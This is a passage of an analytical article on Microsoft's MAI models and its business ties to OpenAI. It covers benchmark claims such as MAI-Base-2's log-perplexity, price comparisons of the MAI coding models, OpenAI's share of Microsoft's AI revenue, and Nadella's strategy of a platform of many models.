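Suleyman made a bolder comparison at a staff meeting the same day, according to a Business Insider account relayed by 凤凰网 in *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). He told employees that Microsoft now had a stronger base model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, codenamed Spud, and had trained it with a quarter of the computing. The comparison relied on Microsoft's technical information about OpenAI's models, and Suleyman told staff that the tests had been private and confidential. Microsoft declined to comment, and OpenAI did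 not respond.

An ordinary competitor could not have made this comparison, because OpenAI does not sell access to its base models or disclose how much computing each one takes. Testing a rival's model is different from training on its outputs, so the comparison does not contradict Microsoft's claim of a clean lineage. But it gave Suleyman's team an exact target, which is close to what had worried the FTC's staff about such partnerships.

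OpenAI soon made part of the comparison public. On November 22 its chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by how well they predict unseen text. The measure, log-perplexity, is lower when a model gives higher probability to the token that comes next. Suleyman replied the same day, with OpenAI's permission, that MAI-Base-2 scored 0.819 on OpenAI's evaluation set. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as placing it "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

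That claim is more modest than the one he made to staff in October. He may have been more careful in public, or the private tests may have used different text. OpenAI's own figures ranged from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 to below 0.8 for its newest models, one of which scored about 0.76. MAI-Base-1 scored 0.878. Microsoft had improved by 0.059 in one generation but was still the same distance behind OpenAI's best published result.

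Suleyman added that the scores were directly comparable because Microsoft and OpenAI used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI has published several of its tokenizers for anyone to use, so sharing one does not by itself show that Microsoft drew on its licence.

### Why a better base model is not yet a better product

A base model is trained only to continue text. When it is given a question, it may answer or produce a list of similar questions, because both occur in its training data. Post-training makes the model usable. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, on the preferences of human judges, and on tasks such as fixing a program, where software can check the result.

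A strong base model makes post-training more productive, but a company with better practice tasks, or more computing power to run them, can overtake one that started ahead. In October, MAI-Base-2 was still in post-training, and Microsoft gave no release date or public benchmarks for it. Ehsan (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*, warned that an early lead could fade during post-training and that OpenAI could release something better first.

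Microsoft had compared its unfinished model with the foundation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already replaced. The newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, came out on September 29, more than two weeks before Suleyman spoke. According to the independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), it scored 5 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and cost 64% less per task.

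### The seven models of November 17

At its Ignite conference a month later, Microsoft released seven more models, including two for coding, one for computer security and an image generator. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) emphasised cost. The table shows Microsoft's own comparisons.

| Model | Rival | Microsoft's claim |
|---|---|---|
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Better quality at less than 2% of the cost per task, on the CyberGymE2E security test |
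| MAI Code 2 | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% of the coding quality at about 40% of the price |
| MAI Code 2 | Anthropic's Opus 5.5 | 96% of the performance at 5% of the price |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna | Equal performance at 65% of the price |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 | Equal performance at 20% of the price |

The most striking figure, that MAI Code 2 costs 5% as much as Opus 5.5, is due in large part to Opus's high price. If Microsoft measured quality and price the same way in both of MAI Code 2's comparisons, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol also delivers about 98% of Opus's performance, at an eighth of its price. GPT-6.1 Sol is the harder comparison, and a model nearly as good for 40% of its price would be an achievement. Artificial Analysis had found in September that no cheaper model matched Sol's intelligence, and placed it 2 points below GPT-6 Astra on a separate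 index of coding agents.

How well the model compares depends on the test. *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) reported its scores on the MSBench benchmark but also described a "SWE-Atlas cliff", apparently a steep drop on another coding test. A customer whose work resembles that test would get less for the money than Microsoft's headline suggests.

For general reasoning, the company's website still offered MAI-Thinking-1 in mid-November, five months after its launch.

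### Which models run Microsoft's products

Microsoft's alternatives to OpenAI also include Anthropic, whose Claude models it added in September 2025 to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software. Copilot had until then depended on OpenAI's models. In June 2026 Suleyman told Bloomberg that Anthropic was "extremely expensive" and that Microsoft's goal was to "reduce and ultimately eliminate" what it paid, as quoted in The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays*. The Stack interpreted the June launch as a declaration that Microsoft would not replace its dependence on OpenAI with a similar dependence on Anthropic.

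With several suppliers, Microsoft can use different models for different tasks. Transcribing a recorded meeting, for instance, is a narrow and frequent task that a small specialised model can do well. Planning a long research project across a company's files is rarer and harder, and may justify an expensive model. Copilot users often see only one assistant, so Microsoft can change the model behind a feature without asking customers to switch.

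In July 2026 Microsoft began replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with MAI models in some features, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft chose tasks for which its own models were cheaper or made it easier to meet requirements to keep data in a particular country. It was also testing its transcription model in Teams and Copilot, and introducing its image model in Bing and PowerPoint.

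Excel shows how a smaller model can take over part of a product. Microsoft used Frontier Tuning to train an MAI model on spreadsheet work, and claimed in June that the result matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with up to ten times the efficiency (Microsoft AI). GPT-5.4 was no longer OpenAI's latest model by then, but Excel needs a model that is good at spreadsheets, and its skill at other tasks hardly matters. MAI-Code-1-Flash similarly gave Microsoft a cheap model for quick programming tasks on GitHub, alongside its suppliers' larger ones.

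Stan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of Copilot's traffic in July. MAI's share was therefore less than half, and possibly far less, since the report gave no percentage. Request counts are also an imperfect measure, because a thousand short transcriptions may cost less, and matter less to customers, than a few long tasks that only the strongest models can finish.

Microsoft intends that share to grow. In June Suleyman presented the models as part of a system that Microsoft would own down to its Maia 200 chips (Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026*, 2026), and in July Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash* described the laboratory's goal as "Microsoft products, powered by Microsoft models". Microsoft has partly reached that goal with cheap models for narrow tasks. To replace OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the most demanding parts of Copilot,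 it would need a finished model that matches them. MAI-Base-2 is its first serious attempt to build the foundation for one.

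## What the accounts and the arguments say about partner or rival

While Microsoft trained models to replace OpenAI's, OpenAI became one of its largest customers. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, about 7% of its total of $331.8 billion. In the next quarter it was $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue for the quarter and two-thirds above the previous year's quarterly average. Bishop pointed out that the $10 billion was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences for PCs and Surface devices.

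Microsoft first published a full figure in its annual report of July 2026. The accounting researcher Olga Usvyatsky suggested that the disclosure may be related to OpenAI's plans to list its shares, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*. The technology writer Ed Zitron, in *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70% Of FY26 AI*, also cites the $6.0 billion that OpenAI owed Microsoft at the end of June, which is about three months of payments at the year's average rate.

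### Four ties in the accounts

OpenAI buys computing from Azure, pays Microsoft a share of its revenue and licenses its models to Microsoft, which also owns shares in OpenAI. Each of these ties affects the accounts differently.

The $24.1 billion combines computing and the revenue share, and Microsoft has not published the split. OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was nearly $6 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter*. At the reported rate of 20%, Microsoft's share would have been about $1.2 billion, while its total revenue from OpenAI averaged $6 billion a quarter that year. Computing therefore probably made up roughly four-fifths of the total. Sacra's *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft* cites an OpenAI projection, made before the April cap, of more than $13 billion in revenue-share payments across 2026 and 2027,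 mostly to Microsoft. Even at that pace, computing would account for well over half of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI.

Jackson Ader, an analyst at the investment bank KeyBanc, told Bloomberg that he would view Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI more favorably if more of it came from services. Revenue from services shows that OpenAI needs something Microsoft sells. But a dollar of revenue share adds more to profit than a dollar of services, because Microsoft collects it at almost no cost, while it has to buy and power servers to sell computing. Microsoft's property and equipment rose from $205 billion to $313 billion in the year to June, and its annual depreciation rose from $22.0 billion to $34.3 billion.

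Microsoft's shareholding in OpenAI affects its profit but not its revenue, and the effect varies widely. The shareholding added $7.6 billion to Microsoft's net income in the quarter to December 2025, when OpenAI completed its restructuring. Microsoft (2026) reported that it added $480 million in the quarter to June 2026, after reducing net income by $1.6 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. By June 2026, Microsoft had paid in $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*.

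The licence saves Microsoft the price of a model, though it brings in no revenue itself. In the summer of 2026 Jay Parikh, who runs Microsoft's CoreAI engineering group, told staff to use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their work in GitHub Copilot. He said this would get "greater value from our token investment", The Next Web reported. Microsoft had begun putting its own MAI models into some products only weeks earlier.

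Because the ties are separate, Microsoft can compete with OpenAI in one area without losing its income from another. When an MAI model replaces an OpenAI model in Excel, OpenAI still pays Microsoft the same amount for Azure. If a business switches from ChatGPT to Copilot, though, Microsoft gains a subscriber but loses its 20% share of the ChatGPT subscription, and perhaps some Azure sales.

### How Bloomberg reached 70%

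Bloomberg estimated that OpenAI supplied more than half of Microsoft's AI revenue in the year to June, and probably about 70%. It had to estimate because Microsoft has disclosed the size of its AI business only twice, both times as an annual run rate, which is the revenue of a short period scaled up to a year. In April 2026 Microsoft put that run rate above $37 billion, up 123% from a year before.

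Bloomberg assumed the business kept growing at 123% a year, or about 22% a quarter. Starting from a run rate of $37 billion in the March quarter, this gives roughly $25 billion, $30 billion, $37 billion and $45 billion for the four quarters of the fiscal year. The average is $34 billion, and OpenAI's $24.1 billion is 71% of that.

Zitron also divided the $24.1 billion directly by $37 billion, which gives 65%. That result is too low because the $24.1 billion is revenue for a whole year, while the $37 billion is the annual pace of a single quarter near the end of that year. When a business doubles every year, its pace late in the year is well above its revenue for the year.

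It is safe to conclude that OpenAI accounted for more than half of the AI business's revenue for the year. For OpenAI's share to fall below 50%, the business would have needed revenue of over $48 billion. On Bloomberg's assumptions, it had brought in about $23 billion by the end of March, so the June quarter would have had to bring in more than two and a half times as much as the quarter before.

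The exact figure of 70% is less certain, partly because Microsoft may not count everything OpenAI buys as part of its AI business. According to 杨 in *微软AI营收严重依赖OpenAI，营收占比或达70%*, a spokesperson confirmed that the $24.1 billion covers all sales to OpenAI as well as the revenue share. If some of those sales are for ordinary storage, for example, and Microsoft leaves storage out of its AI total, the true share is lower.

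The estimate also covers OpenAI only as a customer. Much of the remaining $10 billion presumably comes from Copilot subscriptions and model access on Azure, for which OpenAI is a leading supplier. Microsoft's AI business would therefore depend considerably on OpenAI even if OpenAI bought nothing from it.

### What Microsoft saves by switching models

Microsoft currently has more to gain from replacing Anthropic's models than OpenAI's, as an invented example shows. Suppose a Copilot feature handles a million requests a month. Microsoft can run an OpenAI model on its own servers for $10,000, and the published terms of its licence include no per-use fee. An equally good Anthropic model costs $25,000, because the price has to cover Anthropic's computing, research and profit. A small MAI model that can do the same job for $4,000 would save $6,000 a month if it replaced the OpenAI model and $21,000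 if it replaced the Anthropic one.

| Model that MAI replaces | Monthly cost under the licence | Monthly saving | Monthly cost after 2032 | Monthly saving after 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10,000 | $6,000 | $25,000 | $21,000 |
| Anthropic | $25,000 | $21,000 | $25,000 | $21,000 |

If adapting and testing the MAI model costs $100,000, Microsoft recovers the money in about five months by replacing Anthropic's model, or in about 17 months by replacing OpenAI's. For a harder task, Microsoft might need an MAI model that costs as much to run as OpenAI's. Replacing OpenAI's model would then save nothing, but replacing Anthropic's would still save $15,000 a month.

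If OpenAI charges the same price as Anthropic once Microsoft's licence ends in 2032, as the right-hand columns assume, the saving from replacing OpenAI's model more than triples. A laboratory takes years to build, so Microsoft can't wait until 2032 to start one. A good model of its own would also help Microsoft even if it kept using OpenAI's, because OpenAI could not charge much more than it would cost Microsoft to switch.

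The example leaves out the large cost of training MAI's models, which Microsoft has to pay whether or not its products use them. It also undervalues freed-up chips. In June 2026, Nadella told the analyst Ben Thompson in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* that Azure was short of capacity and was turning away new AI laboratories. So a chip that is no longer needed to run a large model for Copilot can serve a paying customer instead.

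### Suleyman's case for owning the model

Nadella gave Thompson a technical reason for the self-sufficiency that Suleyman wants. He argued that a company should not design AI chips without also building models, because the chips, the network and the model work most efficiently when engineers plan them together. A company that only runs other people's models has to accept their design.

Microsoft has the chips to train far larger models than MAI-Base-2, if it chooses to give them to MAI. In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reported, in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, that the company was building several "Fairwater" data centers, each with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 GB200s, less than a tenth of the chips in one such site.

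The main difficulty with Suleyman's plan is that Microsoft has to divide a limited supply of chips between Azure customers, its own products and research. Thompson recalled that Azure had narrowly missed expectations in January 2026 after Microsoft allocated more computing to its products and research. He suggested that an Azure customer might conclude, "I'm competing against my supplier". Nadella replied that he had to think about how Microsoft would be doing ten quarters later, and that MAI's models would bring in revenue. On an earnings call in October 2025, he had similarly defended spending on Microsoft's own models because "in the long run that's what's going to differentiate us" (CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*).

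Ten quarters is a reasonable period for judging a new laboratory, so the argument is hard to refute yet. Nadella was less convincing about the present. When Thompson asked whether he wanted MAI's models eventually to be fully competitive at the frontier, he answered, "They are," but that same month Microsoft was comparing its best reasoning model with Anthropic's mid-range one.

The licence may help MAI catch up. Nadella said Microsoft had "two frontiers", its own models and OpenAI's, and attributed some of Microsoft's performance gains to a form of distillation using OpenAI's technology. He did not say which models had benefited. If they included MAI-Thinking-1, his remark would contradict Microsoft's claim of a clean lineage. He may well have meant a separate line of smaller models derived from OpenAI's, because he also said Microsoft wanted one lineage it controlled "end-to-end". When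 Thompson noted that this access was limited in time, Nadella agreed and added that five years remained.

### Nadella's platform of many models

Nadella's broader strategy depends less on MAI winning. He told Thompson that every Microsoft product would offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and MAI, as well as any that customers supplied. Microsoft would earn money from data centers, products and the tools for choosing and adapting models. MBI Deep Dives' *Nadella's truth* interpreted his position in November 2025 as a willingness to accept a smaller market share if the market grew large enough.

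Nadella has set out the economic argument in two essays. In June 2026 he wrote that "the real opportunity is not in picking the best model" but in building a system that learns from a company's own work, as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *You can never offload human learning*. In December, in *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence* (Nadella, 2026), he borrowed from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1961 that people should stop searching for information when another search would cost more than it was likely to return. Nadella thinks companies should buy intelligence the same way, paying for a stronger model only where it improves the result enough to justify the extra cost.

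His best example is a system that Microsoft built with Unilever to process trade claims. The team started with a frontier model, collected records of its work and used them to tune open-weight models, which did about as well as the frontier model on the same test at a fraction of the cost. Nadella pointed out that trade claims don't become more complicated each time a laboratory releases a better model. He also described "decision engines", small models that choose from a fixed list of options in milliseconds and can direct each request to a cheap or an expensive model.

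The argument serves Microsoft's interests. Battelle (2026), in *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?*, read the June essay as a rebuke to OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that its remedy would "conveniently" require other firms to rely on companies like Microsoft. Microsoft's stake in the argument is a reason to look closely at Nadella's examples, though it doesn't make them wrong.

Thompson doubted that models were so easy to swap. A model works inside a "harness", the software that gives it tools, files and instructions, and the two increasingly seem to depend on each other. Microsoft had launched Copilot Cowork, an agent for longer office tasks, in close collaboration with Anthropic. Thompson suggested its model was "not easily substitutable". "No, it is," Nadella replied. He said the Cowork he used already ran mostly on OpenAI's GPT models, in the same harness as GitHub Copilot. Thompson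 added an editor's note that Microsoft's FAQ still described Cowork as using Anthropic's models.

Patel had raised a deeper problem in 2025, in a question quoted in *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If models learn to improve on the job, he argued, copies of the leading model could work throughout the economy and combine everything they learned. The company that owned it would then pull further ahead, and Microsoft's choice of other models would be worth little. Nadella's later remarks to Thompson partly answer this. He wants each company to keep its own tests, records and tuned models, so that what an AI system learns at one firm stays there. This could work if firms insist on it, but a much better model would give them a strong reason to share their data.

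Models are easy to substitute when the task stays the same, as with trade claims, but much harder to substitute when a better one makes a new product possible. Programming shows both. Nadella wrote in December that GitHub Copilot Fusion, which combines several models, had just taken first place on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents at much lower cost. But he had acknowledged to Thompson that Anthropic changed the market with a model that could work through a programming task by itself, although Microsoft had entered the market first and owned GitHub.

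A platform of interchangeable models would not guarantee OpenAI a place on it either. Nadella expects the partnership to last mainly because the two companies are tied together until 2032, as each other's customers and through the licence. He compared the partnership to Microsoft's work with the German software company SAP on the SQL Server database, after which Microsoft "went on to do other things". Those included business software that competes with SAP's.

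### Landlord to OpenAI

Zitron thinks Microsoft has little to show for its AI spending except OpenAI. He counts $261.3 billion of capital expenditure since the start of 2022 and argues that Microsoft has come to depend on one unsustainable client. The Next Web came to a similar but milder conclusion, that Microsoft was still mostly OpenAI's landlord. Thompson asked about a different kind of dependence, whether Microsoft had been "lulled to sleep" because it left too much model development to OpenAI. Nadella answered that Microsoft was a competitor in AI only because of the early partnership.

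Zitron's comparison is unfair in one respect, because the capital spending serves all of Microsoft's customers. Azure's revenue passed $100 billion in the year to June, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026). Even if all of OpenAI's $24.1 billion counted as Azure revenue, it would be less than a quarter of the total. 杨 reported that Microsoft added about $51 billion in commercial bookings in the June quarter, mainly from customers other than AI start-ups. Azure is short of capacity, so Microsoft could presumably rent much of OpenAI's share to other customers.

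But OpenAI would be most likely to stop paying when demand for AI was weak everywhere, and replacement customers would then be scarce. Microsoft's exposure to OpenAI is also growing. OpenAI contributed the most to growth in annual bookings, according to 杨, and its share of Microsoft's total revenue was higher in the September quarter than in the year before it. Microsoft's contracted backlog, the sales it has signed but not yet delivered, was $677 billion in September (AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*). OpenAI's additional $250 billion Azure commitment equals more than a third of that, although OpenAI may already have used some of the commitment.

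Zitron is right about the concentration, but that doesn't mean Microsoft can't become a rival, because a company can sell computing to a competitor for years. Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI's models for the most demanding tasks is the more serious obstacle.

### OpenAI's own route to independence

At the same time, OpenAI is reducing its dependence on Microsoft. It has contracted for computing from Oracle and Amazon. Nadella told Thompson that he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to build their own data centers eventually. He thought this made sense for them, and said OpenAI was still "a major tenant". He also had not wanted to commit all of Microsoft's computing to one customer.

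OpenAI's reasoning resembles Microsoft's in the invented example. When OpenAI moves work from Azure to its own data centers, it stops paying Microsoft's margin on that computing, but it still owes Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030 or until it reaches the cap. If OpenAI left Azure, Microsoft would lose sales but not all of its income from OpenAI.

The two companies already compete for the same customers. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, is a direct alternative to GitHub Copilot and helped lift OpenAI's revenue in early 2026. OpenAI also sells ChatGPT to businesses that might otherwise buy Microsoft 365 Copilot, and its Frontier platform overlaps with Microsoft's tools for agents. Microsoft's annual report lists unnamed "AI-first application companies" among the competitors to Office, a description that fits OpenAI.

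### Integrated companies and standalone laboratories

An integrated company can pay for AI research out of its other businesses. Microsoft's operations generated $58 billion in cash in the September quarter, of which $18.6 billion remained after capital spending, according to AlphaSense. A standalone laboratory usually has to sell shares to fund growth on that scale. When Anthropic filed to list its shares, Stratechery (2026) called its core business very profitable but warned that competition might consume the profits, while investors faced "endless dilution". Microsoft also has millions of people using its products every day, so it can add a new model to those products without first finding customers for it.

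None of this gave Microsoft the best models or kept it ahead in programming tools. Anthropic changed what developers expected from an AI assistant without having GitHub or a large cloud business. That is good evidence that owning the data centers and the products is not enough when another company's model is clearly better.

Microsoft's record is a poor basis for a general conclusion, though. Until October 2025 its contract barred it from pursuing AGI independently, so its late start in frontier models reflects its deal with OpenAI as well as any weakness of large companies. If MAI does catch up, the result will be just as hard to interpret, because Microsoft has had access to OpenAI's technology throughout. OpenAI is not a very good example of a standalone laboratory either, since it grew on Microsoft's money and computers and is now building up its own products and computing supply. Google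 is a much cleaner test, because it trains its own models on chips it designs and sells the models through its own cloud and products.
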